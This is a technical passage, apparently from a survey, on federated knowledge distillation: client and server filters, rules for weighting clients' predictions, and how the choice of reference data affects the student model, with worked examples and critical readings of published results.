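Selective-FD applies one filter at each client and another at the server. The client's filter estimates how familiar a reference image is, using the density ratio

w_k(x) = p_k(x) / u(x)

Here p_k is the density of the client's own data and u is a uniform density over all possible inputs. Suppose an image's only feature is its brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a client's images are spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8. The ratio p_k/u is 5 inside that range and 0 outside it. An image with a brightness of 0.3 is unfamiliar, so the client sends no prediction for it.

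Real clients don't know p_k, so they estimate the ratio from two samples: n_k private examples and n_u points drawn from the uniform distribution. The estimate is the function w that minimises

(1 / 2n_u) · Σ_uniform w(x)² − (1 / n_k) · Σ_private w(x) + (β / 2) · ‖w‖²

The middle term favours high values on the client's own data, and the squared term penalises high values everywhere else. The last term keeps the function smooth, and β sets how strongly. With unlimited data and no smoothing, the best value at each point is p_k(x) / u(x). For CIFAR-10, the clients apply the method to features from a pretrained network instead of raw pixels. Clients with two classes estimate a separate ratio for each class and send a prediction if either ratio is high enough.

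Each client sets its threshold using some of its own images that it held back from training. At a setting of 0.25, a quarter of these images score below the threshold. The client therefore withholds its prediction for about a quarter of the images that resemble its data, but it also rejects more of those that don't.

The server averages the predictions it receives and discards the result if the highest probability is below 1 − τ/2. The top class therefore needs at least 0.5 when τ = 1, and nothing is discarded when τ = 2. If the clients' filters work perfectly in the ten-client example, only client 3 sends a prediction for the 3, and the combined prediction is correct and certain. If clients 5 and 8 also send predictions, each of the three digits gets a probability of about a third, and a server with τ = 1 drops the image. But if only client 8 responds, the combined prediction is a confident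 "8", which the server keeps because its filter removes only ambiguous predictions.

Shao and colleagues found that accuracy fell when either filter's threshold was too strict, which left few reference images for distillation, and when the thresholds were too lenient, which let bad predictions through. *DaFKD* (2023) instead keeps all the predictions but gives less weight to those from clients whose training data is unlike the image.

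### Why a model's own confidence is a poor filter

A simpler filter would keep a prediction only if the model's highest probability is above some limit. This needs no extra estimate, but it fails when a client has only one class. Training on that client's data never penalises the model for predicting that class, so the model gives it a high probability for every image. In the ten-client example, a limit of 0.9 would keep all ten predictions. A limit of 0.99 would drop the predictions of clients 2, 5, 8 and 9, which are the only ones apart from client 3's that give any information about the image.

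Shao and colleagues used ROC-AUC to compare how well filters rank correct predictions above incorrect ones. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with one class per client, confidence scored only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing. So did an energy-based filter, which learns a score for how typical an image is of the training data. They suggest that this filter overfits because it has no unfamiliar examples to learn from. The density ratio did much better, and the models trained with it were more accurate. Confidence may be more useful when clients have many classes, which this comparison didn't include.

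### What the filters gain

The filters made the largest difference on CIFAR-10 with one class per client, where Selective-FD reached 81.0% accuracy with soft labels and FedMD reached 15.8%. With two classes per client, the lead was only 1.1 points with soft labels but 19 points with hard labels, because hard labels leave out the small probabilities that can correct a bad average. Shao and colleagues also varied the skew on MNIST with a Dirichlet split. FedMD did well when the Dirichlet parameter was above 0.1 but lost accuracy below that, while Selective-FD stayed accurate even at 0.001. Filtering therefore seems most useful when the clients' classes barely overlap or when they share only hard labels.

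With one class per client, Selective-FD's accuracy was similar to that of parameter averaging (FedAvg) on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and lower on Fashion-MNIST, but it sent far less data and revealed less in an image-reconstruction test. The FedAvg clients made only 11 updates between averages, which limits client drift. The other methods in the table would compare much worse with FedAvg, so their failure to learn from extreme skew was not inevitable.

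The medical experiment used chest X-rays in three classes: healthy lungs, COVID-19, and other lung infections. Each of four simulated hospitals had 1,000 images from only one or two classes. The reference data was 1,500 unlabelled images covering all three. With some of the earlier methods, sharing predictions made the hospitals' models worse than training on local data alone. Selective-FD beat the best of the earlier methods by 19.4% with hard labels and 4.0% with soft labels. The test set had only 200 images, so a difference of four percentage points would be eight images.

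X-rays may also be harder to filter than digits. A density ratio measures whether an image resembles the client's own data, not whether the client's model can recognise the disease. Hospital B might reject a clear case of tuberculosis because it came from an unfamiliar scanner, and accept a tumour because the rest of the image resembles its own X-rays.

Azuma and colleagues tested Selective-FD under different conditions, with 100 clients and reference images from another dataset. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.05, their own method was about two points more accurate than the others when they tested the server's model on all classes. Selective-FD was the most accurate, by less than one point, when they tested each client's model on that client's own mix of classes. Its clients uploaded 3.9 MB per round in total, compared with 4.8 MB for DS-FL, whose clients send every prediction. This suggests that Selective-FD's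 clients withheld only about a fifth of their predictions. Filtering may therefore help less when many clients hold each class and the reference images match none of them exactly.

### EdgeFD's cheaper filter

Estimating the density ratio takes a lot of computation for a small device. With 5,000 private examples and 5,000 uniform points, a client must first invert a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix, and the work for this step grows with the cube of the number of uniform points. It must then compare each reference image with all 10,000 examples and points.

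*Federated Distillation on Edge Devices* (Mujtaba, Radchenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced EdgeFD, which replaces the density ratio with distances. Each client uses k-means, a standard clustering method, to find one centre for each class in its own data. It sends a prediction for a reference image only if the image is close enough to a centre or is one of the client's own private images. A client with one class makes one comparison per image instead of 10,000 and needs no uniform points. EdgeFD also drops the server's filter.

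With one class per client, EdgeFD reached 98.9% accuracy on MNIST, 88.6% on Fashion-MNIST and 82.6% on CIFAR-10. These figures are higher than Selective-FD's, but the comparison is uneven because Mujtaba and colleagues copied the other methods' results from Shao and colleagues and used different networks in their own experiments. On IID data, local-only training with their networks scored 88.8% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 86.1% in the earlier experiments. In the test with several classes per client, they also gave each client three classes, while Shao and colleagues gave each client two.

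The reference data may explain more of the gain. EdgeFD's clients create it by sharing 10% to 20% of their private images, which they also keep for training. Every reference image therefore comes from a client that has its true label, and the filter always lets that client respond. In the ten-client example, client 3 would have trained on the same image of a 3 that the others can't classify. Hospitals could reproduce this only by sharing real patients' X-rays with the server and one another. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest synthetic images or added noise as safer substitutes, but leave testing them to future work.

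## How conflicting predictions are combined

Filters such as Selective-FD's remove some bad predictions, but the remaining predictions may still disagree, and the student model must be trained on a single target for each image. Weighting every client equally counts guesses as much as informed predictions, while giving one client nearly all the weight makes the target reproduce that client's mistakes. Kovalchuk and colleagues derived a bound that describes this trade-off.

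### Bias and variance

Let q_i(x) be client i's list of probabilities for a reference image x, and w_i(x) that client's weight. The weights add up to one, and the combined prediction is p(x) = Σ_i w_i(x) · q_i(x). The bound compares it with p*(x), the prediction of the single model that minimises the average loss over all clients. The mean squared distance between the two, ε, is at most

B² + σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ) · χ)

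| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B² | squared bias: the error that would remain if every client could train many times over and average out the effects of chance |
| σ² | a limit on how much chance, such as the order of the training batches, moves one client's prediction |
| ρ | a limit on how far the clients' chance errors go together, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical) |
| χ | the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the images: 1/M for equal weights on M clients, and 1 if a single client has all the weight |

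With the invented values σ² = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, equal weights on 20 clients give χ = 0.05 and a variance term of 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.029. Equal weights on only four of them give χ = 0.25 and a variance term of 0.065. Using just those four therefore lowers the bound only if it reduces the squared bias by more than 0.036.

Suppose these four clients have trained on 3s and are right about them on average, while each of the other 16 wrongly moves probability e from "3" to "8". With equal weights on all 20, the combined prediction is off by 0.8e on both digits, so B² = 2 × (0.8e)² = 1.28e². This exceeds 0.036 when e is above about 0.17. Clients that have never seen a 3 will usually have a larger e than that, but clients that have seen a few dozen may not.

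The calculation compares two upper bounds on error, and the true errors can lie anywhere below them. The prediction with the higher bound, whether or not it comes from the four clients, could therefore be the more accurate one.

Because clients' predictions are correlated, averaging can't reduce the variance term below σ²ρ, which is 0.02 here, even with unlimited clients. Bilbeisi, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CRAD*, point out that clients' predictions become dependent when the clients repeatedly learn from one another. If ρ rises to 0.5, the variance terms become 0.105 for 20 clients and 0.125 for four. Both are much larger than before, and the advantage of using 20 clients rather than four shrinks to 0.02.

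### What longer distillation cannot correct

Suppose the right probability for a class is 0.9, the combined prediction gives it 0.6, and the student starts at 0.2. If each pass over the reference images halves the student's distance from its target, the student moves to 0.4, 0.5, 0.55 and on towards 0.6. Its error never falls below 0.3, however long it trains. A student that started at 0.8 would get worse, because it would also move towards 0.6.

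Kovalchuk and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let F be the average loss over the clients, and suppose the student takes T distillation steps of size η. At a randomly chosen step, the expected squared slope of F is at most

[ 2(F_start − F_min) / (η · T) + L · η · ν² + ζ² ] / (1 − m)

L limits how quickly the slope can change, ν² is the noise from small batches, and m is a constant below 1. More steps shrink the first term and smaller steps shrink the second, but neither changes ζ². That term grows with ε, the error of the combined prediction, and with the mismatch between learning from the reference images and learning from the clients' own data, so it can stay above zero even if the combined prediction is perfect. The proof assumes that all clients use models of the same size, although the method doesn't require it.

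The result covers one round, in which the target stays fixed. Before the next round, the clients train on their private data again and produce a new target, which could be worse than the last. Without limits on how private training changes the models, Kovalchuk and colleagues' theory can't guarantee improvement from round to round.

*Towards Model Agnostic Federated Learning Using Knowledge Distillation* (2021) shows that more exchanges between clients can make their models worse. It analyses two clients that take turns as teacher and student, using kernel regression, which is simple enough to give exact results. Each exchange loses some information, and the loss is especially severe when the two clients hold different data. The paper's experiments with neural networks showed the same pattern.

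### Weighting clients by density

To reduce the bias, Kovalchuk and colleagues give more weight to clients whose models respond to an image in a familiar way. Each client sets aside 20% of its private examples, runs its model on them and fits a Gaussian mixture to the logits, with one bell-shaped component for each of its classes. (The paper's appendix instead describes fitting the mixture to altered copies of the private data.) For a reference image x, the mixture gives a log-density ℓ_i(x), which is high when the logits resemble those for the client's own examples. The weights are

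w_i(x) = exp(τ · ℓ_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(τ · ℓ_j(x))

The original version uses τ = 1, and a smoothed version uses τ = 0.25. If two clients have log-densities of −2 and −6, the first gets 98% of the weight at τ = 1 and 73% at τ = 0.25. Smoothing therefore lowers χ from 0.96 to 0.61, close to the 0.5 that equal weights would give. Smoothing is useful early in training, when a client's model may have overfitted its own data and its density estimate is unreliable.

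Selective-FD lets clients withhold predictions, but this method's weights always add up to one, so the prediction that looks least unusual gets the most weight even if no client can recognise the image. The method may also work poorly when a client has only one class, as confidence-based filters do, but the experiments don't test this because every client has at least two.

The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of 20 clients on a test with all classes. Yahoo Answers contains questions and answers on ten topics. The CIFAR-100 and Yahoo models were pretrained, unlike the CIFAR-10 models.

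| Dataset | Classes per client | Equal weights | Density weights | Smoothed density weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 of 10 | 21.7 | 39.5 | 38.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 of 10 | 65.3 | 69.0 | 71.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 of 10 | 75.4 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| Yahoo Answers | 2 of 10 | 49.6 | 56.5 | 56.7 |
| Yahoo Answers | 9 of 10 | 61.9 | 62.0 | 62.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 of 100 | 52.7 | 59.8 | 60.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 of 100 | 66.8 | 64.9 | 66.2 |
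| CIFAR-100 | 90 of 100 | 69.4 | 67.7 | 68.4 |

With two classes per client on CIFAR-10, an average of four clients in 20 have data for each class, as in the worked example, and density weights add 18 points. With nine classes per client, 18 clients have data for each class, and concentrating the weight mostly discards useful predictions. The paper concludes that its methods match equal weights when the clients' data are similar. That holds for Yahoo Answers, but on CIFAR-100 the unsmoothed weights score about two points lower than equal weights when each client has 50 or more classes.

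Even the improved 39.5% is far below the 80.8% of a single model trained on 10,000 labelled images of all ten classes. Each score is the best test-set result from any round, so the scores are somewhat optimistic. The clients' data must have overlapped, because 20 clients with 5,000 images each hold 100,000 in total, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. This overlap would tend to make the clients' errors more alike.

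Kovalchuk and colleagues also compared their methods with SCAFFOLD. SCAFFOLD was as accurate or slightly better with up to four classes per client, and sharing predictions was as accurate or better with five or more. The paper calls the cases with up to four classes "low heterogeneity", although everywhere else it treats few classes per client as high heterogeneity. If the class counts are right, SCAFFOLD was as accurate or slightly better when the clients' data differed most. The paper's results table omits SCAFFOLD, so readers can't check whether the class counts or the "low heterogeneity" label is wrong.

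### Comparing the image with each client's data

*DaFKD* judges the image itself instead of the model's response to it. It needs no public data, because the clients jointly train a generator that produces synthetic images. Each client also trains a discriminator, a small classifier that learns to tell the client's own images from the generated ones. If this training succeeds perfectly, the discriminator's output for an image x is

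p_k(x) / (p_k(x) + p(x))

where p_k is the density of client k's data and p is the density of all clients' data together. The server divides these outputs by their sum to get the weights. If four clients in 20 have 3s, and have equally many, p_k is five times p at each of them and the output is 5/6. The other 16 clients get 0, so each of the four ends up with a quarter of the weight.

In tests with 20 clients at α = 0.1, *DaFKD* reached 72.8% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, while its version of FedDF reached 66.8%. Most of that lead can't come from the weighting, because using equal weights lowered the method's accuracy by only 0.3 points on SVHN. The same change lowered it by 6.5 points on Fashion-MNIST. At α = 0.05, FedProx was about two points more accurate than the full method on both Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST.

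The paper concludes that its method solves the problem of uneven data, because its generalisation bound has no term for how much the clients differ. But the bound is very loose, since it multiplies the training loss of a central model by the number of clients plus one, which is 21 in these experiments. The method's accuracy on SVHN still fell from 87.3% to 51.1% as the data became more uneven (from α = 10 to α = 0.05).

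### Letting clients answer "unknown"

A client can also train its model to flag images it doesn't recognise. In *FedCC* (Ye, Ayan and colleagues, 2026), each client trains first on its private data and then on the reference images. For each reference image, the training target divides the probability between the class the client's model predicts and an extra class, "unknown". More goes to "unknown" when the client's data lacks many classes or the prediction is uncertain. The server weights each client's prediction by the probability it gave to the other classes, then removes "unknown" from the combined prediction.

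In the earlier example of ten clients with one digit each, suppose the image is a 3, and client 3 gives "unknown" a probability of 0.2 while the other nine give it 0.9. Client 3 gets 47% of the weight and each of the others gets 6%. The combined prediction gives "3" a probability of 88%, compared with 10.8% when the server averaged the clients' ordinary probabilities.

With one class per client on CIFAR-10, FedCC reached 67.3% accuracy, while competing methods did little better than guessing. The 67.3% is the accuracy of all the clients' models combined on the server, so it doesn't show how well any single client's model would do alone.

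### Measured accuracy and agreement

Bilbeisi and colleagues use each client's measured accuracy on held-out examples, separately for each class. Their method, CRAD, has no server or reference data. Clients send each other their models, and each student runs the others' models on its own images. For each class, the student drops teachers that had few training images of that class, then drops about half of the rest, those furthest from the consensus. It weights the remaining teachers by

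(n + 4) / (a · (1 − a))

where n is the number of held-out images of the class and a is the teacher's accuracy on them, adjusted slightly towards one half. Every client therefore has to disclose how many examples of each class it holds.

A teacher that gets 90 of 100 images right has a weight of 1,019, and one that gets 9 of 10 right has a weight of 83. But a teacher that gets only 10 of 100 right also has a weight of 1,019, because the weight depends on how precisely accuracy is estimated, whether that accuracy is high or low. Bilbeisi and colleagues rely on the two filters to remove such teachers, and assume that most teachers are reliable. Of the methods they compared, CRAD had the highest accuracy over all classes. *CALM* (2026) objects to such all-or-nothing filters and replaces them with smooth weights, which gave higher accuracy than hard filtering on three image datasets and one dataset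 of spoken commands.

### Comparing the teacher with the client's own model

Nguyen, Wang and Ku (2026), in *FedeKD*, let each client judge the shared knowledge against its own. A client keeps a large private model and trains a small proxy model to imitate it. The server averages the parameters of the proxies and returns the result, which then acts as a teacher for the private model on the client's own labelled examples. For each example, the client measures the disagreement between the private model's probabilities p and the proxy's probabilities q:

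E = ½ · [ KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p) ] / (H(p) + H(q))

Dividing by the two entropies makes a disagreement count for more when both models are confident. The client then compares E with its average over the batch. An example with average disagreement gets a weight of 0.5, and one a standard deviation above the average gets 0.27.

The table shows how the average accuracy of six clients changed, in percentage points, compared with training alone at α = 0.1.

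| Method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Retinal scans | Abdominal scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | −46.0 | −55.3 | −50.4 | −54.8 |
| Proxy as teacher, full weight | −6.4 | −4.2 | −2.9 | −5.0 |
| Proxy as teacher, FedeKD's weights | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

FedeKD removed nearly all the harm but brought no benefit. Across the four datasets and three levels of skew, 11 of its 12 averages were slightly below local-only training. The test favoured local models, because each client's test images had the same mix of classes as its training images, and training lasted only five rounds. The method itself may also hold clients back, because a confident disagreement can mean either that the teacher is wrong or that the client has something to learn.

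Part of the improvement over full weight may come from relying less on the teacher in general, since FedeKD's weights average about one half. Four other ways of measuring reliability, including the entropy of the prediction, also kept the average loss to about two points or less. But in a test at α = 0.5, nearly uniform weights did worse than moderately varied ones, so the choice of examples seems to matter too. The paper's full-weight figures for milder skew repeat those for FedAvg, apparently by mistake, so they can't be used to separate the two effects.

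### Smoothing without a reliability score

In *FedEMA-Distill* (Reguieg, El Kamili and Sabir, 2026), the server takes the mean, median or trimmed mean of the clients' predictions, without scoring the clients, and distils the result into its model. It then sets the new parameters to 0.1 times the distilled model's parameters plus 0.9 times the old ones. Because distillation starts from the old model, this amounts to taking a tenth of each round's step. Smaller steps reduce the effect of chance differences between rounds, such as which clients took part, but they can't correct a mistake that recurs every round.

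With 100 clients on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, FedEMA-Distill reached 80.4% accuracy, compared with 79.0% for a version of FedDF in which clients send predictions and 75.2% for FedAvg. When a quarter of the clients were adversaries, taking the mean of the predictions gave 50.0% accuracy and taking the median gave 78.0%.

These last figures don't fit the paper's description of the experiment, in which 20 clients per round split 10,000 reference images evenly, with 500 each. Every image would then get only one prediction, so the mean and median would be the same. But the reported upload of 0.09 MB is large enough for several thousand predictions, so the clients probably did label many of the same images.

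Taking the median of clients' predictions protects against a few bad clients, but it can also remove the influence of a few good ones. If four of 20 clients correctly give the digit 3 a probability of 1 and the other 16 give it 0, the mean is 0.2 and the median is 0.

The table compares the six rules.

| Rule | How it judges reliability | Where students learn | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kovalchuk and colleagues | how typical the client's logits are | unlabelled reference data | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Yahoo Answers |
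| *DaFKD* | how much the image resembles the client's data | generated images | MNIST, EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN |
| FedCC, by Ye and colleagues | the client's probability for "unknown" | unlabelled reference images | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet |
| CRAD, by Bilbeisi and colleagues | measured accuracy and agreement, class by class | the client's own images | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, PathMNIST (tissue images) |
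| FedeKD, by Nguyen and colleagues | disagreement with the client's own model | the client's own data | Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, four medical datasets |
| FedEMA-Distill, by Reguieg and colleagues | no score | unlabelled reference data | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, FEMNIST (handwriting), AG News |

The number of clients ranged from six to 200, and the networks and baselines also differed, so the published accuracies can't be used to rank the rules.

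### Clients that use labels differently

Most of these rules assume that each image has one best answer, which some clients predict more accurately than others. In FedCC, Ye and colleagues explicitly assume that P(y | x) is the same at every client. The bound from Kovalchuk and colleagues also measures error against the prediction of a single model.

Suppose Hospital A labels a kind of shadow as pneumonia 90% of the time, Hospital B does so 30% of the time, and both otherwise label it as tuberculosis. No weighted average of their predictions can match both hospitals' labels. Equal weights give pneumonia a probability of 60%, and the squared distance from each hospital's labels is then 2 × 0.3² = 0.18. Giving A all the weight reduces its squared distance to 0 but raises B's to 0.72.

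Reliability scores may not detect the conflict. Both hospitals have seen many such shadows, and each model can be accurate by its own hospital's labelling rule, so both would score highly on density and measured accuracy. A filter based on agreement would tend to drop whichever labelling rule fewer hospitals use. FedeKD's comparison with the client's own model would give some protection, but it would also weaken corrections that the hospital needs.

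The server can instead group clients and combine predictions within each group. In *Federated Distillation Methodology for Label-based Group Structures* (Yang and Tae, 2023), the server counts how often each client's model predicts each class on the reference images. It then repeatedly merges the clients with the most similar counts until the remaining groups are too far apart, so it doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance. Each client learns from the average logits of its own group.

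Yang and Tae tested this on MNIST with groups of clients, each group holding two to five of the ten digits. The server recovered the groups almost perfectly. Accuracy was 75% better than FedDF's when each group had two digits, but this advantage shrank as the groups became less distinct, to 15% when each had five. The server still found the right groups when 30% of each client's images were of its group's other digits, but did much worse at 40%.

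The gains were largest for small groups, whose accuracy sometimes fell close to zero when all clients shared one target. But clients in a group whose data includes only two digits can't learn the other eight from each other. If Hospital A joined a group of hospitals that mostly see pneumonia, its model might classify its current patients better but learn little about tuberculosis.

Yang and Tae's groups also differed in which classes they held, not in how they used the labels. Counts of predicted classes may be a poor guide to labelling rules. A hospital may predict pneumonia often because it applies the label broadly or because it trained on many pneumonia patients. Two clients that swapped the names of two equally common classes could have identical counts but disagree about every image of those classes. Comparing their predictions image by image would reveal the swap.

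Smaller groups also lose some of the benefit of averaging. The bias and variance calculation still works if each hospital's own labelling rule replaces p* as the standard. Suppose 20 hospitals divide evenly between the two rules for the shadow. With σ² = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, splitting them into two groups of ten raises the variance term from 0.029 to 0.038 but removes a squared bias of 0.18, so the bound is lower with separate groups. If the rules gave pneumonia probabilities of 85% and 75%, the squared bias would be only 0.005, and the bound would be lower with all 20 hospitals together.

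## How the choice of reference data changes the result

Even a good rule for combining predictions produces targets only for the reference data. The student's behaviour on other inputs depends on how its network generalises from those targets and on what it had learned before. The same clients and rule can therefore produce a good student with one reference set and a poor one with another.

### Why a student can match its teachers and still fail

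Suppose the three hospitals use a public collection of chest X-rays that all came from one scanner. Each hospital's model scores an image for tuberculosis as

z = 2 · x_1 + 3 · x_2

where x_1 measures large shadows in the lung and x_2 measures fine texture. The model turns this score into a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The public scanner blurs fine detail, so x_2 is 0 in every public image.

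The student learns the weights w_1 and w_2 in its score, w_1 · x_1 + w_2 · x_2. Each distillation step changes w_2 in proportion to x_2, which is 0 on these images, so w_2 never changes. The student can therefore match its teachers perfectly on every public image without learning anything about texture. For a patient with x_1 = 0 and x_2 = 1, the teachers give tuberculosis a probability of 95%, while a student that started with w_2 = 0 gives it 50%.

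More images from the same scanner would not help, but starting the student from the clients' averaged parameters could. If those parameters include w_2 = 2.5, the student keeps that weight and outputs 92%. Real networks are less predictable, because one parameter affects many kinds of image, and distillation can change predictions on images very different from the reference data.

A class missing from the reference data may do less harm than a missing feature. Hinton and colleagues' small network learned to recognise 3s without seeing any in training, although it predicted "3" too rarely until they corrected for this. A student could likewise learn something about tumours from public X-rays that show none, provided that those X-rays share features with images of tumours and the small probabilities the teachers assign to tumours are informative.

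Over-representing one kind of image matters most when the student is too simple to match its teachers' predictions on every image. Suppose it can only give the same prediction for two kinds of shadow, while the teachers' combined prediction gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9 for the first kind and 0.3 for the second. The loss is lowest when the student predicts the average of these probabilities over the reference images. That average is 0.6 if the two kinds are equally common, but 0.84 if 90% of the images show the first kind, which is far above the teachers' 0.3 for the second.

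An unfamiliar scanner can also make the targets worse, because the hospitals' models were not trained on its images. A filter such as Selective-FD's might then reject most of the collection.

### FedDF's tests with other data

Lin and colleagues describe FedDF as robust to the choice of reference data. They trained 20 clients on CIFAR images at α = 1 and compared five sources of reference data: other CIFAR images, shrunken ImageNet photographs, STL-10 photographs, images from a pretrained generator, and random noise. Accuracy was similar with all the photographs and the generated images, but fell sharply with noise.

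Further tests on CIFAR-100 used ImageNet photographs as the reference data, excluding every class that overlapped with the clients' classes. Distillation still worked well, and the number of ImageNet classes made little difference. A sample of 1% of the images, about half the size of one client's training set, gave reasonably good results, and 100 distillation steps were enough.

Sixty random points were enough for distillation in the example with points in a plane because they cover a small area of the plane fairly well. Noise failed for images because a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and random values for them almost never resemble a photograph.

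These tests were limited to α = 1, where most clients have seen many of the classes, and the successful reference images all resembled everyday photographs. FedDF's averaged starting point and labelled validation images also limit the harm that poor reference data can do. The student was still less accurate than the clients' combined prediction on ImageNet, where the clients had 1,000 classes and the reference data, STL-10, had ten. Lin and colleagues suggest that this difference in the number of classes widened the gap.

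### Where a mismatch did harm

Xiao and Liu (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Federated Distillation with Domain-Aware Proxy*, kept the distillation method fixed and changed only the reference data. They trained five clients to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, each using reviews of one type of product. The reference reviews came from the clients' own product types, from other types, or from the language model GPT-3.5-turbo. The table gives the server model's F1 score (in per cent), which balances missed cases against false alarms.

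| Test reviews | Reference: clients' product types | Reference: other product types | Reference: written by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other product types | 80.7 | 81.4 | 78.2 |
| Automotive | 79.8 | 80.3 | 75.0 |
| Baby | 84.7 | 84.1 | 80.5 |
| Clothing | 91.4 | 85.0 | 73.9 |
| Health | 77.4 | 75.6 | 68.4 |
| Sport | 81.8 | 78.7 | 72.7 |

With real reference reviews, choosing product types other than the clients' own raised the score on those other types by 0.7 points but lowered the average score on the clients' own types by 2.3 points, mostly because of clothing. Reviews written by GPT-3.5 gave the lowest scores in every row, even though GPT-3.5 had received examples and a vocabulary from real reference reviews. A group of clients with no reference reviews could not use this method.

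Several differences could explain why Xiao and Liu found more harm than Lin and colleagues. Their clients used different language models, so the server could not average parameters, and the student learned from the clients only through the reference reviews. Xiao and Liu also reported each product type separately, while Lin and colleagues reported only overall accuracy. A single overall score would have hidden much of the 6.4-point loss on clothing. The task may matter too, since words that signal a good jacket may rarely appear in reviews of other products.

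The amount of reference data also seems to matter more when clients exchange only predictions. Kovalchuk and colleagues varied this amount on Yahoo Answers, with three classes per client and the smoothed density weights. Going from 500 to 2,000 reference texts raised accuracy by about 17 points, whatever the size of the private datasets. Beyond 2,000, accuracy improved little unless the clients also had more private data. FedDF probably needs fewer reference images because its averaged parameters already contain much of what the clients' models have learned.

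*FedE2E* (Lian and López, 2026) tested reference data for self-driving models in a simulator, using recordings from four towns. One town's recordings served as the reference data. The recordings from each of the other three towns went to a separate client, which trained a model on them and sent it to the server once. The table gives the driving score, which rewards completing routes without infractions. The paper's own method, also called FedE2E, matches the models' internal features and learns from the true driving actions in the reference recordings.

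| Reference town | Model trained on that town alone | FedDF | FedE2E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town03 | 41.9 | 49.4 | 57.5 |
| Town12 | 46.9 | 51.8 | 55.9 |
| Town13 | 50.0 | 49.5 | 54.1 |
| Town15 | 29.8 | 51.4 | 54.0 |

FedDF's scores differ by only 2.4 points across reference towns, which seems to support the claim of robustness, but changing the reference town also changed which towns the clients had. The scores therefore don't isolate the effect of the reference data. With Town13, the largest dataset, as the reference, FedDF did slightly worse than a model trained directly on that town's labelled recordings. When the server has good labelled data, training directly on that data is therefore a useful baseline for distillation.

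Lian and López also reduced one kind of mismatch with little extra computation. The clients' networks used batch normalisation, with means and standard deviations from their own towns. The server ran the reference recordings through each network and re-estimated these numbers, without changing any other parameters. Leaving this step out lowered FedE2E's score from 55.9 to 52.8 with Town12 as the reference. A server could do the same with X-rays from an unfamiliar scanner, but this would not restore detail that the scanner had blurred.

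### FedGen: learning a generator from the clients' models

If no suitable data exist, the server can try to generate them. Zhu, Hong and Zhou (2021), in *Data-Free Knowledge Distillation for Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, introduced FedGen, which needs no real reference data. Its generator produces features instead of images. A feature vector z is the list of numbers that a classifier's last layer receives from the earlier layers. A round works as follows:

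1. Each participating client trains its model and returns the parameters, along with the number of training examples it has in each class.
2. The server averages the parameters and uses the counts to estimate the overall mix of classes.
3. The server draws a class y from this mix and gives it to the generator together with some random noise. The generator produces a feature vector z, and the server adjusts the generator so that the clients' combined prediction for z is y.
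4. The server sends the averaged model and the generator to the next clients, which train on their own examples and on generated features with their labels.

In step 3, the generator minimises

CE( y, σ( (1/K) Σ_k g_k(z) ) )

where g_k(z) is the list of logits that client k's last layer computes from z, and σ turns the average logits into probabilities. Hospital A could thus practise on features for tuberculosis that the server derived partly from Hospital B's model. Unlike in FedDF, the students are the clients' models, and they learn from the label y instead of a soft label. The generated features train only the last layer directly, because they bypass the earlier ones.

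The objective rewards features that the clients' models classify confidently, whether or not those features resemble real ones. Suppose a last layer gives tuberculosis a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and real tuberculosis images have features near z = 2. The loss is 0.127 at z = 2 but only 0.002 at z = 6, so reducing it can move the generated features away from the real ones. Disagreement between the clients' models can move them further. If A's and B's models score every image low for tumours, the generator must produce unusually extreme features to make the combined prediction "tumour".

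Zhu and colleagues support the method with a bound on the test loss of the clients' combined prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ, this loss is at most

L_train + (1/K) Σ_k (d_k + λ_k) + √( (4/m) · (v · log(2em/v) + log(4K/δ)) )

L_train is the clients' average training loss, and m is the number of examples per client. d_k is the distance between client k's features and those of all clients together, and λ_k is the lowest combined loss that one model could reach on client k's data and the overall data. v is a measure of the classifier's capacity. Generated features could lower the bound by bringing each client's data closer to the overall distribution and by increasing m. With v = 100, K = 20 and δ = 0.05, doubling m from 10,000 to 20,000 lowers the last term from 0.50 to 0.38.

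Both benefits depend on assumptions that may fail. The bound assumes that the generated features are close to the real overall distribution, but the generator's objective doesn't guarantee this. The bound also assumes that these features are new, independent examples, although the generator learned them from models trained on the clients' existing data.

Zhu and colleagues tested FedGen with 20 clients, half of which took part in each round. They gave FedDF real, unlabelled images from the same dataset as the clients' images, so its reference data matched the clients' data unusually well. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

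| Dataset | α | FedAvg | FedDF with real images | FedGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.05 | 87.7 | 90.0 | 91.3 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 90.2 | 91.1 | 93.0 |
| MNIST | 1 | 93.8 | 93.4 | 95.5 |
| EMNIST | 0.05 | 62.3 | 70.4 | 68.5 |
| EMNIST | 0.1 | 66.2 | 70.9 | 72.2 |
| EMNIST | 10 | 74.8 | 74.4 | 78.4 |

FedGen was the most accurate of the three except on EMNIST at α = 0.05, where the data were most uneven and the real images helped more. However, the clients made only 20 updates per round, far fewer than Lin and colleagues recommend for FedDF. When clients shared only their last layer on MNIST, FedGen was still more accurate than FedAvg (65.4% against 58.4% at α = 0.1). MNIST and EMNIST contain small images of handwriting, and the only other dataset was photos of celebrities classified as smiling or not, so we can infer little from these results about medical scans.

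### DFRD: when the generator drifts

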